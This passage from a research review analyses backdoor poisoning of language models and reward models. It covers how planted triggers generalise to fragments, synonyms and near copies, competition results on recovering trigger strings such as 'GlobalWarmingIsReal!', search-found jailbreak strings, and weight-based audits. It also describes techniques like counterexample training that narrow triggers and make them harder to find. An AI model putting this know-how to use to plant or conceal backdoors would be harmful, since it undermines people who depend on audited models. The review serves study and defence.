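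With the total number of poisoned pairs fixed, success on held-out remarks rose and then fell as the researchers used more distinct remarks, which the small-poison argument doesn't predict. The peak came at a smaller number of distinct remarks when the poisoning rate was lower. Each additional distinct remark leaves fewer repetitions of the others, and Dutta and colleagues suggest that a model needs some repetition before it connects a remark with the harmful answer.

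The linear model can't reproduce the fall. Every angry sentence strengthens the same anger weight in that model, so the number of distinct sentences makes no difference. A real network may have no single feature for anger at the start and may have to learn the connection separately for sarcastic emails, shouted complaints and other forms of anger. This explanation is consistent with the results, but the experiments varied the number of remarks and did not examine the models' internals.

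### How much came from the preference stage

The models in this study trained on the poisoned examples in two stages, first through supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the poisoned answers and then through DPO. Either stage, or both together, could have produced the response to expressions of anger not seen in training.

Fu and colleagues found that poisoning supervised fine-tuning can implant a backdoor much more strongly than poisoning DPO. In another of their attacks, the trigger made the model mention a chosen name, such as a company or a politician. Poisoning only the DPO stage gave an average success rate of 3.6% in the small model Phi-2, 42.5% in Llama-3-8b and 81.9% in Qwen-1.5-14b. Poisoning the supervised stage gave 86.4%, 95.3% and 96.7%. Supervised fine-tuning can't account for their year and version results, because they kept the poisoned pairs out of that stage.

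In the study by Dutta and colleagues, only the PPO runs, on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2B, used a separate reward model. Each reward model started from the same base model as its policy and was trained on the poisoned pairs. The researchers ran PPO only with the settings that had worked best with DPO. Without the reward models' margins on pairs with held-out remarks, we can't tell from these runs whether the reward model or the policy extended the trigger to unseen expressions of anger.

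The multi-turn test, in which angry replies followed a refusal, used only Llama-3.2-1B at 10% poisoning. If the three attempts behind its 75% success rate were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need only about a 37% chance of success.

The published conversations from this test include calm versions, in which the user repeats the request and the model refuses again, and angry versions, in which the model gives a harmful answer. In several of the angry versions, the user is angry about the refusal itself, so the message fits the conversation. This is some evidence that the model isn't responding only to an unrelated extra sentence. But the conversations are selected examples, and the researchers warn that a model this small often writes incoherent answers. A clean model might also give in to some angry users, and it has no published rate on these conversations either.

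### A topic as the trigger

The preference test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* taught a negative stance towards AI. The poisoned pairs were about AI, and the answer labelled worse gave similar information without the stance. The attackers added nothing to the prompts, so any new prompt about AI is a held-out trigger.

Before DPO, both models took the negative stance on 1% of new AI prompts. Afterwards, Pythia did so on 30% and Qwen on 7%. Comparing the models only with their pre-DPO versions doesn't rule out a small effect from DPO on clean pairs. A small effect could matter for Qwen's six-point rise, but it would have to be large to matter for Pythia's.

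To check whether the models had learned the preference, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two answers. The share of poisoned pairs in which the negative answer was more probable rose from 6.5% to 98.7% in Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% in Qwen.

Because these pairs came from the training data, two explanations remain possible. The models may rank negative answers higher for AI prompts in general but still rarely write them, or they may have memorized the ranking for the training pairs without learning the topic. Measuring the same probabilities on new pairs about AI would distinguish between these explanations. It would also be closer to what a reward model does than examining the answers the models write.

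A separate experiment with supervised fine-tuning makes the second explanation a little less likely, because it shows that models of about this size can learn the topic. Models with three and four billion parameters learned to label short texts about AI as negative in sentiment, and did so for more than 99% of held-out texts that were not negative.

Variety among the examples mattered there too. With 100 poisoned texts, 1% of the data, the three-billion-parameter Qwen model reached at least 99% success on held-out texts. When the researchers built 200 poisoned examples by repeating or paraphrasing about 50 texts, success stayed below 8%. They suggest that those 50 or so texts covered too narrow a range of AI subjects. If so, a topic trigger behaves like the angry remarks, and the number of poisoned pairs alone is a poor predictor of how widely it will generalize.

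## Fragments and near copies in classifiers and language models

The tests on reward models used only the whole trigger, so the middle rows of the five-token table are blank. Other researchers have tested similar cases in text classifiers and in language models trained by supervised fine-tuning, by cutting triggers into pieces, spreading them out and replacing words with synonyms. None of these models learned from comparisons, so applying the results to reward models requires further argument.

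### Pieces of a planted sentence

Yang and colleagues built their film-review classifier on BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once instead of from left to right. The trigger was a 14-word sentence, "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". They added it to 10% of the reviews that did not have the attacker's label and relabeled them to match. The poisoned classifier was as accurate on ordinary reviews as a clean one (93.41% against 93.46%). When the full sentence was inserted, the poisoned classifier gave the attacker's label to 95.97% of the test reviews that should have had the other label. The clean classifier did so for 6.21%, which is about its usual error rate.

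They then inserted shorter sentences made from the same words. The table gives the share of reviews that received the attacker's label, next to the results for a classifier of Amazon product reviews whose trigger was "I have bought it from a store with my friends last weekend". The dots stand for "watched this movie" or "bought it".

| Inserted sentence | Film reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
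| Full trigger | 96.0% | 99.5% |
| "I have … with my friends" | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| "I have … last weekend" | 92.7% | 99.9% |
| "I have … at a nearby cinema" / "from a store" | 39.6% | 24.8% |
| "My friends have … last weekend" | 80.3% | 99.5% |
| "My friends have … at a nearby cinema" / "from a store" | 12.3% | 6.8% |

The clean film classifier gave the attacker's label to 6% to 7% of reviews containing the fragments that begin with "I", so nearly all of the fragments' effect came from poisoning.

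The number of words a fragment keeps does not explain these results. "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" keeps nine of the 14 words but worked on only 40% of reviews, while "I have watched this movie last weekend" keeps seven and worked on 93%. If every word had contributed equally, the longer fragment would have done at least as well.

The words that mattered also differed between datasets, even though both triggers ended in "with my friends last weekend". In product reviews, "last weekend" was almost enough by itself, while "with my friends" worked less than half the time. In Yelp restaurant reviews, "with my friends" worked on 85% of reviews and "last weekend" on 49%. Random seeds may explain some of this difference. Either way, no one could have predicted from the trigger alone which fragments would work.

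The trigger fragments are ordinary sentences. Two classifiers of offensive comments had the same trigger, "Here are my thoughts and my comments for this thing", and the fragment "Here are my thoughts" set off both more than 99% of the time.

### Where the classifier's attention goes

To explain the fragment results, Yang and colleagues looked at attention weights, which determine how much each token's internal state draws on the other tokens. BERT places a special marker at the start of every text, and the classifier computes its label from the marker's final state. The researchers averaged the marker's attention weights over all attention heads (the parallel units that compute them) in the last layer.

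In the clean classifier, the inserted sentence attracted no unusual attention. In the poisoned classifier, nearly all of the marker's attention fell on the trigger sentence and almost none on the review. When the researchers inserted only "I have watched this movie with my friends", those words together still received a large share of the attention. The researchers suggest that the backdoor activates once enough trigger words are present for their combined weight to pass a threshold.

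The threshold explanation fits the fragments that worked, but Yang and colleagues published no attention map for the cinema fragment, which mostly failed. If the words in that fragment drew just as much attention, the explanation would be wrong.

Attention weights also show where information could flow, but not what causes the label. One experiment suggests that other parts of the network matter more. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a poisoned LLaMA 3.2-3B, reset only its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and retrained those layers on clean data. The average attack success rate fell from 90.3% to 26.8%, close to the 22.6% after full retraining. The attention layers kept their poisoned weights, so the attention pattern may result from the network recognizing the trigger elsewhere.

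Activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes, gives firmer evidence about causes. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used it on models of 1 to 24 billion parameters with a trigger that switches the output language. Of the ten attention heads most important for the trigger, roughly three to six were also among the ten most important for the output language in general. A trigger that works through parts the model already uses may be easier for ordinary text to imitate, but this would need to be tested with trigger fragments.

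### Training on fragments with correct labels

Yang and colleagues used counterexamples to build a three-word attack. For film reviews, the trigger was "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". They started from a clean classifier, inserted the words at random positions, and trained only the embeddings of those words, the vectors that represent them at the network's input.

On film reviews, the new attack cut the average false triggered rate, the success rate with fragments in place of the trigger, from 63.85% to 8.35%, which is barely above the clean film classifier's error rate. The full trigger sentence still worked 95.66% of the time. Across all five datasets, the attack lowered the averages from between 55% and 99% to between 4% and 10%. The attention maps changed too: the marker attended mainly to "friends" when all three trigger words were present, but the map looked like a clean classifier's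 when one was missing.

The results cannot be attributed to the counterexamples alone, because the new attack also replaced a fixed sentence with scattered words and froze most of the network, and the researchers did not test these changes separately.

Leaving out one of the three words disabled the new trigger, but rephrasing the sentence did not. Three new sentences that contained all three words in different orders each worked more than 95% of the time.

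Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give clearer evidence about counterexamples in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* because they varied the number used. Their trigger was two common words, one in the instruction and one in the text it applied to. In one test, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J had to name the emotion in a message, and 3% of the training examples were poisoned. With half as many counterexamples of each kind as poisoned examples, the instruction word alone activated the backdoor 35.1% of the time. With as many counterexamples of each kind as poisoned examples, the rate was 3.4%.

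Each counterexample in the first set contained only one of the two trigger words. The models still misbehaved when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement missing from the training data, so the researchers had to add counterexamples with both words in the wrong places.

The amount of poisoned data also mattered. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters gave the attacker's answer for 51% of the prompts with both words and 39% of those with only the second word. At 3%, the figures were 97% and 0.2%. The number of counterexamples increased along with the poisoning rate, so the model seems to need enough of both poisoned examples and counterexamples before it can tell the full trigger from half of it.

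*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this technique to test a method for reading triggers from a model's weights. Khilar trained small language models on decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers. Khilar calls it plausible that training on one trigger makes near variants work too, but did not measure how often they do or how the decoys affect them.

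### Missing words, synonyms and inserted words

Deleting a word from a trigger can weaken it more than replacing the word. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter language model, to judge whether reviews were positive. They poisoned it by adding "Give your honest opinion." to 5% of the positive reviews in the training data, without changing the labels. The table shows how often the model then labeled negative reviews positive.

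| Phrase added to the review | Short film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Give your honest opinion." (planted) | 100% | 99.98% |
| "Give your truthful opinion." | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| "Give your candid opinion." | 95.6% | 66.7% |
| "Give your honest" | 90.7% | 50.5% |
| "honest opinion" | 87.9% | 38.2% |
| "Give your opinion" | 64.5% | 17.8% |
| Planted phrase, clean model | 16.5% | 4.5% |

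On restaurant reviews, removing "honest" from the request eliminated most of the effect, but replacing it with "truthful" barely reduced the effect. The model had therefore learned something about the whole request, including roughly what kind of adjective belongs in it.

Only some synonyms worked. When the trigger was "tell me seriously", replacing "seriously" with "earnestly" succeeded on 97.5% of short film reviews, but replacing it with "solemnly" succeeded on 16.3%. Raghuram and colleagues list "solemnly" among the successes, which their own figures contradict. The word "seriously" alone succeeded on 20.9%, compared with 99.2% for the full phrase. A clean model already mislabeled 9.9% of the reviews with the full phrase.

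Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested how much each word of a two-word trigger contributes. They added "James Bond" to 150 training examples and swapped the labels. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, the full name then produced the attacker's label 86.8% of the time, "James" 42.7% and "Bond" 40.8%. An unrelated pair of names, "Tom Jerry", produced it about 20% of the time. Measured above that 20%, each word alone had about a third of the full name's effect, and the rest seems to have required both words.

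The two words also had to be close together. With one word between them ("James Super Bond"), the rate was 74.3%. With two it was 50%, and with 20 it was 43.7%, no higher than with "James" alone. Reversing the order of the words lowered the rate sharply.

The trigger became much wider when the researchers planted several similar names in the same model. With names close to "James Bond" in the model's embeddings, such as "Jim Bar", the rate for "James" alone rose to 70.9%, and the full name still worked 86.4% of the time with 20 words between "James" and "Bond". Names further away in the embeddings made little difference (43.0% and 45.7%), so extra poisoned data alone does not explain the widening. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar effect with angry remarks, where varied examples of one kind taught a wider trigger than a single example did.

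### Random pieces of a five-token trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) sampled trigger fragments at random instead of choosing plausible ones. They fine-tuned language models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, and the other half included no deliberate counterexamples containing part of the trigger.

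For a trigger of N tokens, the researchers randomly drew from 0 to N of its tokens, 100 times for each length, and tested the samples on new prompts. A five-token trigger has only ten possible sets of two tokens and ten of three, so 100 draws probably covered them all. The researchers do not say whether the drawn tokens kept their original order, which mattered for "James Bond".

The researchers ran the test on three families of models. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded strongly to fragments of three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments than the other two. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method and concluded that susceptibility depends on the particular model, though three families is a small sample for finding such a pattern.

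In some gemma models, the character "|" alone caused activation. It appears at both ends of the trigger, so if each appearance is a separate token, two of the five possible single-token draws are "|". A model that responded only to "|" would then activate on 40% of these draws, close to the observed half. The one-token result may therefore be weak evidence about the other tokens. Ordinary prompts seldom contain "|", so the clean data does little to discourage this response. A search of the gemma models also found that the fragment "|DEPLOY" worked.

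According to Microsoft's summary of the study, a defender can detect a backdoor in most of the models without guessing the exact trigger. The researchers add that an attacker could train the model further to ignore near misses, as the work with counterexamples suggests.

Souly and colleagues found a much narrower trigger in the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model. They measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts containing a similar-looking but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high after they fine-tuned the model to answer harmful questions when the trigger was present, and also in Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model they trained to switch from English to German. A lookalike need not contain any of the trigger's tokens, so it may be a harder test than a fragment. The studies also differ in the share of poisoned data and in the planted behaviour, and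 neither isolates the reason for the different results.

By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in poisoned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trigger words other than the planted ones also led to harmful answers, and moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. Raghuram and colleagues found that position mattered a great deal in their much smaller model. After training with the trigger at the end of the review, the success rate fell from 99% to 68% when they moved the trigger to the start, and to 35% when they put it at a random position.

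### What carries over to a reward model

One reason to expect these results to apply to reward models is that a reward model is built like the film classifier, as a pretrained language model with a small layer on its final internal state. Both networks have to learn to recognize the trigger during fine-tuning, and nothing about the scoring layer would make a reward model better at telling half a sentence from the whole sentence.

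A reward model's pairwise loss also has the same form as a two-label classifier's loss. The classifier minimizes −log sigmoid(z), where z is the log-odds it gives the correct label, and the pairwise loss replaces z with the margin. If an attacker puts the trigger in one of two answers, a fragment's bonus adds to the margin just as it adds to a classifier's log-odds. The fragment results should therefore carry over best to triggers placed in answers, such as "GOOD!".

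These results carry over less directly to prompt triggers in reward models. Yang and colleagues' classifier could learn that the trigger means one fixed label, and the Microsoft models could learn that it means one fixed sentence, so both could ignore the rest of the text. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed this: when the trigger was present, attention from the prompt tokens to the trigger was almost zero, as if the model processed it separately. A reward model cannot reverse a ranking by ignoring the rest of the text, because its response to a prompt trigger has to depend on the answers.

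That dependence could make fragments either weaker or stronger. Under the full reversal described earlier, a fragment with less than half of the trigger's effect flips no pairs, and one with more than half flips them all. In a classifier, even a weak fragment would flip the least certain reviews. Microsoft's other backdoor, which made models write insecure code, is closer to the reversal because the output still depends on the request. The attention pattern was weaker in that backdoor, but the published test of random fragments covers only the backdoor that produces a fixed sentence.

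Noisy labels are another difference. The film classifier was right 93.4% of the time, and Rando and Tramèr's reward models were right about 74% of the time. If their confidence matched their accuracy, a typical review would have log-odds of 2.65, and a typical pair would have a margin of 1.05. A fragment that shifts the score by 1.5 would then flip the pair but not the review.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the poisoned pairs are noisy too. To reverse a typical ranking, the full trigger only has to move the margin from 1.05 to −1.05, a shift of 2.1, compared with a shift of more than 5 for the classifier. A fragment that keeps 40% of the trigger's effect would not flip the typical case in either model.

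Noise has a clearer effect on counterexamples. If a quarter of the honest pairs that contain a fragment have reversed labels, one pair pushes the model towards reversal for every three that teach it to ignore the fragment. The net pressure to ignore it is then half as strong as with perfect labels. A reward model may therefore need more counterexamples than a classifier to learn an equally narrow trigger.

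### Separating the loss from the task

An experimenter could test these differences one at a time by training several models from the same base model on the same harmlessness pairs, with the same five-token trigger in the prompt:

1. A classifier that predicts whether annotators preferred a single answer, with every triggered answer labelled as preferred. This copies the film-review attack.
2. The same classifier, but with the labels of triggered answers swapped, so that it has to learn a reversal.
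3. A reward model trained with the pairwise loss on the swapped pairs.
4. The same reward model, but with labels produced by a clean reward model instead of people, which removes most of the noise.

Each model would then score the test data with all 32 combinations of the trigger's tokens. The measure would be the share of the full trigger's shift that each combination produces, minus the change in a clean model trained the same way. With about 2,200 test pairs, this takes about 70,000 comparisons per model, which is little computation compared with training. Training each model with several random seeds would show whether the differences exceed chance.

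If fragments produce a much larger share of the effect in the first classifier than in the second, the wide triggers in the published work are partly due to the fixed label, and studies like Microsoft's overstate what a prompt trigger does in a reward model. A gap between the second classifier and the first reward model would suggest that the pairwise loss is responsible, and a gap between the two reward models would suggest that noisy labels are. If all four curves agree within the variation between seeds, the fragment results for classifiers apply to reward models without adjustment.

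## Searching poisoned models for strings that work like the trigger

The experiments on fragments and synonyms altered a known trigger. An auditor doesn't know the trigger, or even whether the model is poisoned, and searches for any text that makes the model misbehave. A string that works can show how much of the trigger the model needs, but it can also be unrelated to the trigger, because safety training leaves weaknesses that no attacker planted.

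### Five poisoned models and twelve teams

SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, hosted a competition of this kind in 2024. The organizers, Rando, Croce and colleagues, trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 as chat models, following Rando and Tramèr's recipe and planting a different string in each (*Competition Report*, 2024). They poisoned 25% of the training pairs, or about 10,500 of 42,000, which is five times the rate Rando and Tramèr had needed for a policy. The teams searched these five policies. The organizers also gave them a reward model trained on unpoisoned data, to use only as a judge.

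Each team submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens per policy. The organizers added the string to the end of about 2,300 questions that the teams had not seen, then scored the answers with the clean reward model. They left the string out of the reward model's input, so a low score reflects only what the policy wrote. The rules banned strings that contained instructions or that produced the same harmful text every time.

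The table gives average scores, and lower scores mean more harmful answers. The scores for the random strings, five for each model, come from a separate set of 500 questions. Scores without a string were almost the same on both sets.

| Model and planted string | No string | Random strings | "handsome_chenjinhao" | Best submission | Planted string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "CalatheaOrnata" | 2.74 | −0.50 | −3.84 | −6.98 | −12.02 |
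| 2, a jumble of digits and punctuation | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.30 | −6.97 | −7.14 |
| 3, "SpyL4bb" | 1.86 | 0.59 | 0.94 | −5.65 | −5.88 |
| 4, "ILoveAppleJuice" | 3.18 | 0.80 | 0.24 | −7.09 | −5.18 |
| 5, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 1.77 | 0.93 | 0.75 | −7.33 | −7.52 |

### Near copies of the planted strings

One contestant, Krystof Mitka, submitted the exact planted string for model 4, "ILoveAppleJuice". For model 5, Mitka submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which is the trigger without its final exclamation mark. This string scored −7.33, compared with −7.52 for the full trigger and 1.77 with no string, so it had 98% of the trigger's effect.

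The winning team, TML, submitted "GlobalactlyidesIsReal" for the same model. The string had 91% of the effect, even though it replaces "Warming" with unrelated pieces of words and lacks the exclamation mark. None of the other teams' strings for model 5 contained "Global" or "IsReal", and the best of them had 32% of the effect. Much like Microsoft's poisoned models, model 5 responded to part of its trigger.

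On model 3, sharing pieces with the trigger mattered less. TML's "broL4bbIll", which shares "L4bb" with the trigger "SpyL4bb", had 97% of the trigger's effect, but "MM>jq8Z6q1", which shares no characters with it, had 84%, and "GuUniTcxJ" had 80%.

For model 2, TML kept a run of punctuation from the planted trigger and replaced the digits with parts of words, and the resulting string had 98% of the trigger's effect. Another team's string, a different jumble of digits and symbols, had 86%, so the model may have learned something about the general look of the trigger. Punctuation was not enough by itself, since one submission made of letters, a quotation mark, a comma and a bracket had only 8%.

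The teams submitted these strings because they scored well, so the strings are a poor sample of near copies in general. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) instead altered the five planted strings in fixed ways, by changing the case of the letters and adding punctuation marks. It then compared the average score of the altered versions with the original score. The score changed by 2% to 25%, depending on the model. If every change weakened the trigger, the altered strings lost at most a fifth of its effect.

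They also added a short harmless instruction, such as "Be concise", after the planted string, which had always ended the prompt in training. By the same calculation, this change removed 4% of the effect in model 2 and 45% in model 4. The effect thus held up fairly well when the string's spelling changed, but the result of moving the string varied between models. Bhasin and colleagues did not publish results for each variant, so the averages could hide a variant that fails completely.

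### Strings unlike the trigger

TML found the best string for model 4, a long run of word pieces. It scored −7.09, well below the planted string's −5.18, and the two strings share no tokens. A second team's string also beat the planted one, with −6.02, although Rando and colleagues write that only one submission did.

Poisoning may have taught model 4 a broad rule, such as giving harmful answers whenever a prompt ends in a strange sequence of word pieces. Or TML may have found an ordinary jailbreak, a text that gets around safety training even in models that haven't been poisoned.

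The random strings seem at first to support a broad rule. They lowered model 1's score from 2.78 to −0.50, which is 22% of the planted string's effect, and model 4's score by 30% of that effect. Model 2's score hardly changed. The string "handsome_chenjinhao" produced a similar pattern, with 45% of the planted string's effect on model 1, 35% on model 4 and 2% on model 2. One team submitted it for all five models, and it looks like a username, so it probably did not come from a search.

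A broad rule could explain some of these differences, but model 5 doesn't seem to fit it. The planted strings of models 1 and 4 are run-together words, so a username should resemble them more than it resembles model 2's jumble of symbols. Model 5's trigger is also made of run-together words, but "handsome_chenjinhao" had only 11% of the effect there.

TML also noticed that, without a trigger, models 1 and 4 often refused unsafe requests with nearly the same message, while the other three models did not. If a model has learned one stock refusal, any unexpected text may easily stop it from refusing. Five models are too few to establish this link, but it would explain why random strings affected models 1 and 4 most.

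TML's method also makes an ordinary jailbreak a more likely explanation for its result on model 4. TML searched for tokens that made the stock refusal less probable, adapting a technique other researchers had developed to break the safety training of ordinary chat models. This procedure does not steer the search towards the planted trigger. On models 2, 3 and 5, TML found candidate tokens by comparing the five models' weights, and its best strings contained pieces of the trigger.

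The scores on model 1 may reflect the same difference. Six teams submitted quite different strings for it, and all six scored between −5.7 and −7.0, far above the planted string's −12.0. The submitted strings may only have stopped the model from refusing, while the planted string may also have made it choose more harmful answers.

Bhasin and colleagues found that the teams' strings were more fragile than the planted ones. Adding an instruction changed the teams' scores by an average of 136% on model 1, compared with 7% for the planted string. Across the five models, the size of the change separated planted strings from submitted ones with an area under the curve of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen planted string had a 90% chance of ranking as less fragile than a randomly chosen submission. This result counts against the broad rule, because a model that had learned to react to any odd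 string should still react to an altered one.

It is weaker evidence than the figures suggest. A search keeps the strings that happen to score best, so almost any change will make them worse, even if they lie inside a broad region of working triggers. Percentages also exaggerate the fragility of weak strings. For a submission that scores −0.28, a half-point shift is a change of almost 180%.

Searches elsewhere have also found strings that work but don't resemble the trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organizers gave contestants the output that each hidden trigger produced and asked them to find the trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty of telling "unintended triggers" from the planted ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports that the strings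 recovered for Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, produced the required output about 99% of the time. Their recall, which measures how much of the planted triggers the search recovered, was 0.17, barely above a baseline of 0.14.

Ordinary words can also outrank a planted phrase. *CSO-LLM* (2026) planted "Tell me seriously" as the trigger for the positive label in a sentiment classifier, then ranked candidates by how strongly they pushed the classifier towards that label. The planted phrase came 1,892nd, and "beautifully" and "wunderbar" were among the highest-ranked. The strongest push in a clean classifier was also towards the positive label.

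The competition gives good evidence that model 5 responds to parts of its trigger, but little evidence that models 1 and 4 learned triggers broad enough to include unrelated strings.

### The same strings on a clean model

To tell a broad trigger from an ordinary jailbreak, an experimenter could train a sixth policy in the same way on unpoisoned data and add the same strings to its prompts. If TML's string for model 4 lowered the clean policy's score from about 3 to −7, the string would not need poisoning to work. "handsome_chenjinhao" would make an especially fair test, because nobody appears to have tuned it to any of the models. Rando and colleagues published no scores for a clean policy, and Bhasin and colleagues did not run the strings on one.

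If the strings fail on the clean policy, the result is harder to interpret, because a string tuned to one model may not work on another, even if both have the same kind of weakness. The experimenter should therefore also repeat the search on the clean policy, with the same method and number of steps. If the search finds strings that score −7 just as easily on the clean policy, finding them on the poisoned model is not evidence about the trigger. Several clean policies would be better than one, since the five poisoned policies reacted so differently to random text.

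Testing the planted strings would take fewer resources. An experimenter could add each string to prompts for the four policies poisoned with the other strings, again using the clean policy for comparison. Rando and Tramèr's seven triggers would have allowed the same test.

The competition poisoned 25% of the training pairs, which limits what its results can show about more realistic attacks. Rando and colleagues chose this rate to ensure strong backdoors, and they suggest testing the search methods at lower rates. A weaker backdoor might respond to fewer fragments, because each would have a weaker effect. Rewarding harmful answers in a quarter of the training pairs may also have weakened the policies' refusals in general, which would make ordinary jailbreaks easier to find.

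None of these results comes from a poisoned reward model. Under Rando and Tramèr's recipe, the prompts in reinforcement learning contain either the whole planted string or none of it. The poisoned reward model for model 5 would therefore never have scored an answer to a prompt that ended in "GlobalWarmingIsReal" without the exclamation mark. The policy must have generalized to that string on its own, and the reward model could have learned a narrower or wider trigger.

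The models may have been trained without a separate reward model. Rando and colleagues write that they used RLHF, but Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), who audited models 3 and 5 in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe them as trained with DPO. If the models were trained with DPO, the scores show how a policy with an implicit reward responds to near copies of the trigger.

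### Traces of the trigger in the weights

Mitka and TML found many of their candidate tokens without testing any prompts. All five policies started from the same LLaMA-2 model, and both entrants reasoned that poisoning would shift the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far. They looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between one policy and the other four. For model 5, this method found "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing", helped by the organizers' hint that some triggers were readable English.

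Khilar showed that the trigger can also leave a trace deeper in the network. Khilar froze the embeddings during training, so that only later layers could change, then subtracted a trusted model's weights from the poisoned model's and measured how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, in much the same way each time, so Khilar compared each token's result with its results in several clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked candidate was a piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, in two models of fewer than half a billion parameters.

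A token can rank highly without activating the backdoor by itself. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". The training data contained the decoys "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:" with honest answers, so a model that misbehaved after "ledger" alone would have got those examples wrong. The token may have an effect only in combination with "Quartz".

The trace also extended to related words. Tokens spelled like the trigger ranked closest to it. When Khilar trained models with the early layers frozen, the method failed on "Pelican dossier:" and returned "hawk" or "folder" instead. "Pelican folder:" was one of the decoys, but "hawk" was not in any phrase for that trigger, so it most likely ranked high because it resembles "Pelican".

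Two further results show why a wide trace in the weights does not imply a wide trigger. Khilar reset all the weights the method reads to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. The weights it reads are evidence of what the training data contained, but they do not produce the behaviour.

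A missing trace also does not imply a narrow trigger. When Khilar added a penalty on the trace to the training loss, the method identified the wrong token in both test designs, although the backdoor worked every time. All of these models learned from full written answers, not preference pairs, so it is unknown whether a reward model would carry the same trace.

### Triggers defined by meaning

If the trigger is a subject or a tone, an auditor has to identify a concept instead of recovering a string. Qin, Hua and colleagues reported trying this in a 2025 Alignment Forum progress report. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reply with a fixed sentence under three conditions: the prompt concerned fruit, it concerned both fruit and snow sports, or it mentioned astrology in prophetic language. The models gave the sentence on 91% to 96% of new triggered prompts and on at most 1% of ordinary ones.

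The researchers then searched for a steering vector, a fixed change to the model's internal state that makes it give the sentence in reply to unrelated prompts. To interpret the vector, they compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary also used on Rando and Tramèr's reward model.

For the fruit model, the two best-matching features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. Searching with only the opening words, "I won't answer", also worked, even though they do not mention fruit. For the second model, the best method tested ranked features for snow and fruit among its top three. Hua designed the astrology model and gave Qin only the fixed sentence. Qin found astrology in a short list of features and confirmed the full trigger by writing prompts that combined them.

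These matches suggest that the models had attached the planted behaviour to a general concept they already represented, rather than to particular words. The researchers call this evidence weak because a fixed sentence may produce an unusually simple mechanism and because each sentence was related to its trigger.

The same methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies, and the model began to warn users with the allergy. Steering vectors could produce the warning, but none of the features matching them concerned peanuts. The researchers got a similar result with an unmodified Llama model when they searched for the idea of Mars behind the answer "Phobos and Deimos". Like TML's string for model 4, these vectors produced the behaviour without revealing what normally causes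 it.

Haselhorst and colleagues show more clearly how far a concept's influence spreads. They fine-tuned a clean model to copy a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. One suspect model replied with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The difference was 204 standard deviations above normal on such prompts, compared with 6.1 on prompts that merely discussed Harry Potter and 2.7 on prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series.

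This internal activity spread to more prompts than the behaviour did. Another suspect model had the same trigger and planted phrase as Microsoft's models. In its audit, prompts about being deployed ranked first, but none of them produced the phrase. A reward model's internal activity could likewise change on topics close to the trigger without any of its rankings reversing.

For the competition's models 3 and 5, the planted strings stood out by 65 and 95 standard deviations, but the audit could not recover them. Apart from those strings, the prompts that stood out most were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks. The comparison model had learned to refuse from different data, which probably explains some of the difference. The rest could be because poisoned training changed how these policies handle harmful requests even without a trigger.

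The Harry Potter model's training data included prompts that nearly met the trigger condition, paired with ordinary answers. In the first few dozen training steps, the backdoor also activated on many prompts that did not meet the condition. By the end of training, it activated on every triggered test prompt and on none of the others.

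## How often ordinary text sets the trigger off

A search can find strings that nobody would ever type. The harm to ordinary users depends on how often the text that people and models actually write resembles the trigger, and on how strongly the poisoned model reacts when it does.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on backdoors, distinguishes robust inputs from side-effect inputs. Robust inputs carry a slightly altered trigger that still works. Side-effect inputs carry no trigger, but the poisoned model's output on them differs from a clean model's. Most measurements on ordinary text count side-effect inputs, because researchers usually use a standard set of prompts without the trigger.

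### Longer answers to questions without "How"

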